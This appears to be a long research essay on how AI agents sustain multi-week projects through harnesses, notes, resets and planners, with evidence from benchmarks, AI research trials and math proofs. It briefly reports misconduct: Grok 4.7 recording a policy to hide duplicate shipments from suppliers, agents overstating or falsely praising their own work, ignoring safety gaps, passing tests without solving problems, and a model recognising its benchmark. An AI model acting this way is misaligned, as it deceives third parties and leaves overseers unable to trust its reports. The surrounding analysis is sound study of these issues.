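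Using a stronger model does not reliably make a team of agents safer. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less with two other models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

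Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, so they were less likely to notice the missed cases. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. On the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker on the news task, and the study tested only Anthropic models.

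Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager describe what the whole system had to do to be safe and to make one programmer responsible for safety, with permission to change any file. Cursor had a similar problem with agents of equal rank, none of which would take on the hard parts. In both cases, an agent could stay coherent on its own task for as long as necessary without anyone keeping track of the larger goal.

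### Who keeps the plan

The compiler took two weeks to build in sessions that averaged less than three hours, and Cursor's migration ran for over three weeks with regular fresh starts. A project can evidently go on for weeks even if no single agent does. But some way of deciding what the project needed next had to last throughout. Cursor's planners did this within the goals its engineers had set. In the compiler project, the tests were enough until all 16 agents got stuck on the kernel and Carlini had to step in.

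The planner does not have to work through the whole project. Carlini did not have to follow every session, and one planner can hand over to another as long as the project's files record the reasons for earlier decisions. But a planner's mistakes do more damage than a worker's. A worker that loses track wastes one short session, while a planner that misunderstands the goal can send hundreds of workers in the wrong direction, and tests of their separate tasks may not reveal the mistake.

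## Keeping a project on course across many sessions

One planner can hand a project over to another only if something persists between them. During a session, an agent's understanding of the project is in the model's context, where the model can reread what it has seen and done. Between sessions, that understanding can survive only in written records, such as notes, code and test results, and in the harness, which determines when an agent starts, what it reads first and what it may do.

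*The Horizon Gap* leaves open how much of the ability to finish long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness. If the records and the harness keep the payroll job coherent, ten two-hour sessions may work as well as one 20-hour session. If coherence depends mostly on what is in the model's context, every restart loses something that notes can't replace.

### What happens at a restart

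Suppose the agent in the third session of the payroll project finds that the bank rejects amounts with fractions of a cent, so it makes every module round to the nearest cent. Four sessions later, an agent that knows nothing about the bank is tidying the tax module. Whether it keeps the rounding depends on what the earlier agent wrote down.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a harness for this situation that borrows from how human engineers work. According to the conference series AI Engineer (2026), an "initializer" agent first turns the client's request into a set of files. One file lists every feature and marks whether each one passes its tests, and another holds progress notes. A Git repository keeps every saved version of the code, and a script sets up the program so each new session can run it.

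In one session of the payroll job under this system, the agent might build a feature, test it and change its flag. It would then save the new code in Git with a comment and add a few lines to the progress notes. When the session ends, the context is lost, including anything the agent read, tried or worked out but did not record. The next agent reads the notes and the latest Git comments, runs the program to check that it still works, and picks a feature that does not yet pass. The list of unfinished features serves as the plan, so the agent does not need to remember one. If the agent in the third session mentioned the bank in its comment, later agents will probably leave the rounding alone.

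The files address specific failures. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's post, reports that agents tried to do too much at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no explanation. Agents in later sessions saw that much of the work existed and declared the whole project finished. A list that still marks 40 features as failing makes it harder for an agent to declare the project finished too early.

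Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that an engineer can build a working version of this setup in an evening with a short script and one structured file. In his view, most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes the same pattern secure, easy to monitor and able to recover from crashes.

### Summaries and fresh starts

An agent can also keep working after its context window fills up by using compaction, which lets it continue from a summary of the earlier conversation. A reset instead clears the context and starts a new agent with a handoff file.

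In a post on building whole applications, Anthropic explains why it once needed resets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a tendency the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, but a reset did. Resets used more tokens, added delay and required a handoff file containing everything the next agent needed.

Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into short sprints. In a run that built a music production program, the coding agent then worked coherently for more than two hours. The full run lasted about four hours and cost $124. The model now provided some of the coherence that had come from the harness. Anthropic concludes that every part of a harness rests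 on an assumption about what the model cannot do, and that these assumptions go out of date.

Other parts of the harness were still useful. Without a separate planner, the builder started coding before specifying the work, and the result had fewer features. Experiments by Cursor and by Lyu and colleagues suggested that resets may help with problems other than context anxiety.

Both methods discard information before anyone knows what later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that avoids this by keeping a complete log of events outside the context window. The harness can still shorten what the model sees, but the model can go back to any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. In the payroll example, an agent puzzled by the rounding could look up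 the point in the third session where it was introduced, but only if it suspected that there was a reason for it.

### Ten days on one research problem

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a project run this way. Over ten days, an agent built at Salesforce reproduced a published result about reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts at a task and learns from their scores. To save time, developers can keep training the model while slower attempts are still arriving, so some attempts come from an older version of it. The published result was that training collapses if the attempts are too old, and that a particular correction prevents this. The agent confirmed both findings with a small model and a large one.

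A "driver" session made the main decisions. When a timer woke it, it read the state of the project, applied the rules it had set in advance, acted, and saved the new state to a file, which the harness required before the session could finish. It also chose how long to sleep before stopping. After every reset, the driver read its files in a fixed order: the latest saved state, the human's earlier decisions, the plan, the open questions and the current experiments. To keep its context small, it read at most 40 lines of any log and had other agents summarise the rest.

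The driver, the agent in charge of the project, woke 211 times in the eight days that it ran on the clock, or about once every 55 minutes. It delegated work to other agents in 438 sessions and ran about 40 experiments. The project remained coherent for ten days, although the driver went through 47 context resets and its context lasted only about four hours on average. Nijkamp and colleagues do not estimate how long a researcher would have needed, which makes the run hard to compare with METR's tasks.

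A human checked in once a day. The agent referred 25 matters to them, and the paper also reports nine decisions that only the human could make. It does not list either group, but it describes the rules for when to involve the human. When a piece of work failed review, a worker tried again with feedback. After a second failure, the work went to a more capable model and, as a last resort, to the human. Some kinds of decision went straight to the human.

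Twenty-five requests in ten days is two or three per daily visit, or one for every eight wake-ups, so the agent evidently didn't need constant supervision. But the number of requests doesn't measure well how much the person contributed, since one answer about which result to pursue could matter more than dozens of routine wake-ups. The harness also saved each answer as a standing decision that the driver reread every time it woke, so advice from the second day could still shape the work on the ninth. The run is good evidence that an agent can work for a day between visits and follow the advice it was given, but it doesn't show that the agent could have managed ten days alone. The arrangement resembles the brief daily advice that Greenblatt recommended for his software projects.

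The driver also kept the other agents on track. Three workers had tried to train the large model on a single machine, and each had stopped at 958 seconds per training step without finding out why the steps were so slow. The driver then listed six possible causes in order of likelihood and gave one worker new directions every half hour, based on its latest measurements. Within one session the step time fell to 180 seconds.

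The people who built the system reported this result from a single run. They did not repeat the run without the files or the reviews, and they call it an existence proof.

Agents that schedule their own wake-ups can also sleep too long. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours in a row, and together they earned nothing. The Salesforce driver had rules and experiments waiting whenever it woke, which probably made long idle periods less likely.

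### How much the harness adds

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures what a harness contributes by removing parts of it and rerunning the same 104 everyday tasks from work, study and private life, such as revising a slide deck from web sources. The harness splits a request into up to six subtasks, passes results from one to the next, and checks the finished product against the original request. When it compresses the context, it keeps that request unchanged.

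With the model GLM-5.2, an agent without splitting or final checks scored 0.771 out of 1. Adding either one raised the score to 0.804, and adding both raised it to 0.821. Checking added about two minutes to an average run of 28 minutes, while splitting added more than ten. With both, a run took 54 minutes. The plain agent still beat the agent with both on 12 of the 104 tasks, and a five-point gap across that many tasks could be partly chance.

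Nine products failed the final check and went back for repair, and six of them then passed. In one case, the subtask that should have edited a slide deck had crashed. The checker found that the file was missing, and the repair step produced it.

The choice of model made a larger difference than the harness's splitting and checking, which added only a few points. In the same harness, scores ranged from 0.613 with a small Qwen model to 0.821 with GLM-5.2. But without the part of the harness that compresses the context and saves results, the agent overflowed its context or lost its place and could not finish tasks, so Zheng and colleagues never switched that part off.

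OneDayAgent's harness compressed the context in 35 of the 104 tasks, and tasks with more compressions did not score systematically lower. That is mildly reassuring about summaries, but the agent worked for less than an hour on average. A month-long project might require summarizing earlier summaries repeatedly, which could lose much more information.

Anthropic saw a bigger effect on a harder task. It asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making simple video games, once as a single agent and once in a harness with a planner and an evaluator. Games made with the single agent's program did not respond to the player. The harness version worked, with some minor flaws, but cost over 20 times as much. The comparison covered only one program, and the engineer who designed the harness judged the results.

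### Lost rules, drifting goals and false records

Compaction can drop a rule without interrupting the work. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested rules that agents reliably obeyed as long as they could see them. After compaction, the agents broke these rules more often because summarisation favours information that helps the task continue over standing rules. The effect was 8.3 times as large for an organisation's own policies as for hard safety norms. This makes sense because a model learns general norms in training but can learn only from its context that a particular bank rejects fractions of a cent. Chen found that keeping the rules in the context unchanged through every compaction took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, though it still failed in some situations.

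An agent can also drift from a goal it can still read. In a 2025 technical report, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in their opening instructions and then pressured them to pursue competing goals. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context. Nijkamp and colleagues cite this report and a 2026 paper by Xinyu Jessica Wang and colleagues to support the view that agents drift more as tasks get longer.

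Repeating the goal helps against forgetting but may not help much against drift, because the old patterns remain in the agent's context. A reset removes those patterns, but it also removes any rule that nobody wrote down. A harness that regularly restarts agents and has each one read the same fixed goal statement addresses both forgetting and drift, which may be why Cursor and the Salesforce team both used fresh starts.

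A fresh start does not correct false records, because the new agent has no reason to doubt them. Anthropic found that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is mediocre. In the music program, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but recorded nothing. If the builder had marked recording as finished, later sessions would have moved on and might never have returned to it.

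Having a different agent check the work helps, although this also takes effort to set up. Anthropic's evaluator at first found real faults but then produced reasons to approve the work anyway, and an engineer had to revise its instructions several times. In the ten-day run, the reviewer was a fresh session that saw the plan and the evidence but none of the earlier conversation. It made seven critical findings in 30 reviews, including that an agent could pass an automatic test without solving the problem. The harness also required agents to cite the source file for every number in the project's files, so that a later session could check it.

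An agent's notes can be accurate and still do harm, because they preserve bad decisions as well as good ones, and a later session may follow a recorded policy without reconsidering it. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by the testing company Andon Labs, reports that Grok 4.7, while running a simulated business, wrote a policy in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers.

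Each session also starts from the code that earlier sessions wrote, and good notes are of limited use if that code is getting harder to change. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* measures how the quality of programs declines as agents work through 196 checkpoints in 36 projects. GPT-6 Astra solves 69% of the checkpoints by the most lenient of the benchmark's three measures, but only 16% by the strictest.

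### Running a vending machine for a year

Most of the projects described so far end when the agent delivers a product. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such work with open responsibilities, where later events can force an agent to return to what it did before. Running the payroll every month is an open responsibility, whereas writing the payroll program ends with its delivery. Splitting the work does less to shorten an open responsibility, because the agent cannot do next month's work today.

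The best-known test of whether agents can keep a long project on course is a simulated vending machine business. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and each task is easy by itself. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) found that every model failed in some runs by misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or falling into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. The failures did not clearly coincide with the context window filling up, so Petersson concluded that memory limits did not cause them. If so, larger contexts or better notes would not have prevented them.

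Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the business harder to run. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. A run uses between 60 and 100 million tokens, while *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives the context limit as 69,000. The agent can therefore see only about a thousandth of a full run at any time, so it needs the tools it is given for notes and reminders.

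Models now handle this quite well. GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,515, and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 at about an eighth of the computing cost. Claude Opus 5 made $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Opus 5.5 $9,235. Andon Labs says the top models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no sign of getting worse, but it also says models misremember prices all the time.

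According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times as much as the best model. If the leading models stay steady all year, lost coherence probably explains little of that gap. The leading models also stand out for finding good prices, which is a business skill.

Vending-Bench scores also reflect how a model approaches the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, although it is among the most capable models available. It recognised the benchmark, recalled details from the original paper and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It also placed small orders and bargained weakly. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model lost coherence.

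A simulated year is also much less than a year of work. A run has 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day, and the simulation skips the waiting in between. Tests with real businesses have been much shorter. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five businesses, and all 15 lost money over 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, having spent very little. Fable 5.2's five businesses made 11 sales but lost about $200 each. Many sound businesses would also lose money in their first 77 hours, so the result is weak evidence of whether the agents could have kept one going.

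### Whether notes can replace experience

A person who spends a month on a job also gets better at it. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in a June 2025 essay that people are so useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up many small improvements through practice. A model may improve during a session, but it starts the next one without those improvements.

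Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, then sending the student away and giving the next beginner written notes on the attempt. He had also seen a coding agent undo a hard-won optimisation after compaction because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even worse outside software, where less of the work is text.

Greenblatt, however, thinks AIs absorb a clear write-up far better than people do. If he is right, an agent may not need to spend a month gradually becoming familiar with a project.

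Some of the evidence favours Patel. METR's contractors were much slower than the code's maintainers, which shows how much experience of a project can be worth, although somebody could write down part of that experience. In one case during the ten-day run, written instructions were not enough. A worker stopped while the job it was watching was still running, which could leave a machine idle. The driver added a rule against this to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. The problem went away only when the harness blocked workers from stopping early.

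Other results from the same run support Greenblatt's view. Once a more capable model had worked out how to train the large model efficiently, cheaper models could follow its written recipe. The project's instructions and review formats still worked after the agent moved to different training software. Written lessons also helped in the earlier experiment on repeated failures. More direct evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, whose fresh agents usually ended with scores close to those of agents that had kept their whole session. But those agents were rebuilding existing programs, so a fresh agent could answer many questions by running the original.

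The test closest to Patel's saxophone example is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which language models control a simulated robot. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then faces ten new scenes, each in a fresh run that starts with those files. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten scenes on the toy piano, abacus and conveyor belt tasks. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

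The piano result shows that an agent, unlike Patel's student, can store a skill as a program and run it in the next session without relearning the skill. But the scores alone do not show how much the practice helped, because a model might have played the melody without it. The laundry result is also ambiguous. A model that never succeeds in practice has no skill to write down, so its failure may come from a lack of ability rather than the limits of notes.

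Much of the disagreement therefore concerns how much of a month's learning someone could turn into text or code. Facts, decisions and procedures seem to transfer well, at least when the harness makes agents follow them, but a feel for what a particular client will like may not. Nijkamp and colleagues propose testing whether a method that trains the model during a project preserves more from one reset to the next than a well-kept set of files does. Their run doesn't provide that comparison because the agent never changed its model's weights.

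## Long tasks that are hard to split

Written records can help a project continue from one session to the next, but somebody still has to decide what each session should do. For gotree and the C compiler, failing tests largely determined that. Much of the work that takes people a month has no such tests.

### What gets in the way of splitting

Sometimes nobody knows the parts of a project until late in the work. When health officials trace an outbreak of food poisoning, the patients' answers decide whether the next step is to inspect a restaurant, a farm or a packing plant. A coordinator can't plan every assignment on the first day but can write them one at a time, so no single investigator has to stay for the whole outbreak. Whoever chooses the next step must still understand what earlier investigators found and ruled out.

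Other projects depend on an early choice. The designer of a programming language must decide whether programmers or the language will manage memory, and that choice constrains most later features. Suppose an agent has an even chance of choosing correctly each time it starts a 167-hour project. If it discovers a wrong choice after eight hours, it loses eight hours on average, and the project takes about 175. If it discovers a wrong choice only at the end, the project takes 334 hours on average. Splitting the later work among many agents does not help, because they all build on the same mistake.

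Checking the work can also be too expensive. A new method for training AI models may work on small models but fail on large ones, and finding out requires a long, expensive training run. Splitting such a project into short jobs helps little, because nobody can cheaply identify which jobs were done badly and need repeating.

The knowledge a task requires may not be written down. A new staff rota for a hospital ward has to follow the written rules on working hours, but the head nurse also knows which surgeon always runs late and which two colleagues refuse to work together. An agent could satisfy every written rule and still produce a rota that fails within a week. Staying coherent for a month would not help unless the agent could ask the nurse or watch the ward.

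Not all of these obstacles require long coherence. The language designer needs good judgment, perhaps for only a day, and the expensive training run requires money and patience. Of the four examples, the outbreak is the most likely to need someone who follows it throughout, although good records could partly replace that continuity.

### Messiness scores

Understanding AI points out that METR's benchmark, like most others, uses tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues tried to estimate how much this matters by counting how many of 16 "messiness" factors each of their longer tasks had. These factors included a novel situation, a limited resource and a need to coordinate with others in real time. The tasks had 3.2 factors on average, and none had more than 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have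 between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on the messier tasks than their length predicted. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower, so a task with a messiness score of 7 would have a success rate roughly 30 points below a task of the same length and average messiness. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success rates that length did not explain.

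The scores cannot show how agents would do on a research paper, because a straight line extended that far would give success rates below zero. They also measure something broader than resistance to splitting. A novel situation may make it hard to identify the parts of a task, but having to react in real time makes a task difficult for other reasons.

Kwa and colleagues found that agents were improving at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks, which would mean that performance on messy work lags behind but follows the same trend. But according to Naam, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Even the messier tasks in METR's 2025 collection may have been too tidy to represent what employees ask for.

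### Judgment on short tasks

Models can show poor judgment even on tasks far too short for them to lose track of anything. According to Newsroom America, the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 included two tests of judgment. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

That test probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset, which METR (2026) had used as one of five tasks when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. According to Epoch AI, Redwood Research collected 560 texts that each take a position in a field such as decision theory, philosophy or AI safety, along with 1,461 arguments against those positions. Experts rated the arguments on seven dimensions, including how strong each one is and how central it is to the position. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the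 experts'.

Experts do not fully agree on the ratings. Between four and six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and from their disagreements the dataset's creators estimate that the best achievable correlation is around 0.85. Noise in the ratings therefore doesn't fully explain why a model scores below that level. A lack of coherence is also unlikely to explain the shortfall, because a model only has to read a text and an argument and then give its ratings, which leaves it very little to keep track of.

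In METR's other test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them. The staff considered none of the evaluations useful, but newer models have improved. METR describes Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", though the bar is evidently lower than being useful to METR.

This second test is harder to interpret because METR's staff know which evaluations they already have, which have failed before and what would be practical to run, while a model may have little of this information. Some of the designs could have been sensible but unsuitable for reasons nobody had written down. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

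### AI research projects

Research combines several of the obstacles to splitting, and people have tested agents on it most closely in AI research. Greenblatt tried his harness on one such project, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well. He estimates that the agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week, compared with 3 to 12 months when he used the harness on his two large software projects.

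The agents were not very good at finding ideas, choosing which ones to investigate or deciding how much effort each deserved. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and also lost time waiting for experiments. Since the harness was the same, an inability to keep a project going probably doesn't explain a gap of ten times or more. The choice of task may explain some of it, because a well-optimised system has few easy improvements left.

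Greenblatt had more success with small, relatively straightforward safety research projects, where the agents completed pieces that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. He often made up for their poor judgment by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work. This is practical when the extra work takes few resources, but not when every experiment needs a large training run.

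Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much more freedom. They had agents write a paper answering the central question of each of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for analysing tables was built to expect. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same problems, graded the results.

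Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension, with full internet access, $3,000 for model calls and additional money for computing. It did all the engineering without help. It repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the more ambitious ones too soon. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no good detector could exist, which one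 reviewer called "a huge leap".

Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, although they could check it at any time. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, that agent used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Its experiments were again too small to support a conclusion, and it made no new contribution.

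Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the team also disclose that they were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Their bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, since AI reviewers also judged the papers inadequate and raised many of the same criticisms. A more serious limitation is that the agents had only six days. The original authors spent far longer and used far more computing, although the agents had to answer only one question from each paper.

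*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gave models a more precise goal, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Fable 5's score may understate what such a model can do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

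Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew of the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

AI can speed up research considerably even if it cannot run a whole project. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

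The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues observe that Luna's 81-page documentation does not mention it. Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, but that percentage does not show how important those decisions are. Choosing the question may matter more than hundreds of choices about how to answer it.

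### Proofs of open conjectures

The strongest evidence that AI can do original research comes from mathematics. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Its system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

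The human task time is unknown because no person had ever finished the task, although experts had tried for years. No agent in that run could have had to stay coherent for more than three days, however many agents took part.

The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach until, as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because some of the judgment about what to try was his, the proof is better evidence that an AI can complete an extremely hard project with expert direction than that it can choose the direction alone.

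The proof also shows that a good check can compensate for inelegant work. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A version from five days later had only 76,000 lines. The first version was evidently far from elegant, like the code in Greenblatt's projects, but that doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

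Other results suggest that the models did more than search until the checker accepted something. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes that the counterexample, which the AI model Fable helped find, is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. On October 18, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the next day, so the main idea apparently came before the computer check of the whole proof.

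These successes do not give a success rate. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and report only the acceptances. A company could likewise try a hundred open problems and report only the five it solved. The five proofs would be correct, but a 5% success rate would be far below the 50% needed for a 50% time horizon on problems of that kind.

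### New ideas or cheap checks

Agents settled these conjectures, so they can have new ideas. A shortage of ideas also doesn't fully explain the failures in AI research, because reviewers liked the agents' first hypotheses, and models that already knew a method still could not get its full benefit.

A better explanation is that mathematics can be checked quickly and reliably, while most research cannot. An agent loses little time on a mistaken lemma if Lean rejects it within minutes, but it can use days of computing on a mistaken belief about model training, and even then the result may be ambiguous. Developers can also train models on work that is easy to check, so models have probably practised mathematical judgment much more than judgment about experiments.

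Comparisons within AI research support the same conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues list several studies in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks that are scored automatically, such as making a small language model train faster. Their own study is also about AI research, but in these studies an agent can try a change, check the score and keep whatever works.

A score is not always enough, though. Epoch AI's task had a measurable goal, and Greenblatt's probably did too, but the agents still made little progress. In both cases experiments were slow or expensive, so the agents could run relatively few and had to choose them well. An agent cannot make up for poor choices in ten attempts the way it could in a thousand.

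The check also has to be trustworthy. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents one that was easy to run: AI reviewers that could read each draft. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but one external tool was much more lenient, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The harsher reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, so the agents dealt with the minor ones and added caveats about the rest. A failed proof check is much harder to explain away. Both papers were bad, so the study also cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

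Proof checkers cannot show whether an unfinished proof is on the right track. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will help prove the Riemann hypothesis. An agent that has worked for two days without finding a proof needs some other way to tell whether to continue, so a quick check cannot entirely replace good judgment. Models seem to have enough of that judgment for at least some problems in mathematics, sometimes with a mathematician's help.

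Conjectures also come with a precise statement of what would settle them. The agents in the Kirgis study had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and their standard was too low. Having a precise statement may matter as much as having Lean check the proof. Researchers could test this by asking agents to pose a new mathematical question and prove something interesting about it. Lean could still check the proof, but the agents would have to judge for themselves whether the question was worth asking.

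Some of the contrast may reflect stronger models. The proofs of autumn 2026 came partly from unreleased systems, whereas Greenblatt used public models from early in the year and Kirgis and colleagues used one from mid-year. But *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model had already disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős in May, before those agents failed at AI research. The evidence suggests that the lack of a check is the larger obstacle, but it comes from different models on different kinds of problem, and nobody has yet varied only the check.

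### Poor judgment and lost coherence

A model with poor judgment can fail no matter how long it stays coherent. Suppose a project depends on ten decisions that nobody can check, and an agent has an 80% chance of getting each one right. It will get all ten right about 11% of the time (0.8^10), even if it remembers every detail of the project.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to show the agent the relevant facts just before it decides. If it then chooses well, it had probably lost track of them, but if it still chooses badly, its judgment is at fault. The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this test because on every turn its harness had the agent read a file with nearly all the instructions. Many of the same failures appeared, including experiments that were too small, so forgetting the instructions was probably not the main cause.

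The original runs did show some loss of coherence. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length but later ignored them, and only one of the two used its single credit for the best AI reviewing tool. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these lapses to agents losing instructions when the harness compresses their context. The conference would have rejected both papers for exceeding nine pages, but shortening them would not have fixed the experiments.

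The bug in the harness forced the agent working on the detector to restart 14 times, and it lost some of its context each time. The agent working on personas restarted only five times. Kirgis and colleagues found no difference in how the two agents failed or in the quality of their papers. The detector paper did score one point lower, and two runs can't rule out a moderate effect, but the restarts do not seem to have caused the project to fail.

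It is less clear why neither agent abandoned a failing approach and started again. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgment or had become locked into their early conclusions. Lock-in would fit the experiments in which models repeated failed attempts that were still in their context. If that was the cause, the agents may have kept their history for too long, and a fresh agent without it might have done better. Both agents could start helpers with an empty context and often did, but rarely to start over. A harness could start over automatically by giving a new agent the question and the data every day or so, but not the failing approach.

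## What a month-long time horizon would and would not show

At the current pace, the best models will reach a one-month time horizon during 2027. An AI system could reach it without any agent working for a full day, and still be unable to hold a job for a month.

### Reaching the milestone in short runs

The payroll program would take an engineer 167 hours, so an agent ten times as fast would need about 17. With good notes, the agent could work in two-hour sessions, and several agents working in parallel could finish overnight. METR would still count the job as one long task, because dividing it takes skill. A system that completed half of all such jobs would therefore have a one-month horizon.

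A better harness could also lengthen a model's time horizon without any change to the model. METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable harness before the main test. Greenblatt thinks better harnesses might make a moderately big difference on METR's tasks, and that they matter most when a task would fill at least a third of the model's context window, as a month-long task almost certainly would.

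A measured time horizon probably depends more on the choice of tasks than on the method of analysis. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) found that reasonable changes to the analysis mostly kept results within the existing margins of error, which are very wide, while the choice of tasks had a much larger effect. Suppose a system completes 90% of month-long software rebuilds but only 10% of month-long research projects. On an equal mix, it succeeds half the time, which gives it a one-month horizon. If four fifths of the tasks were research projects, it would succeed only 26% of the time.

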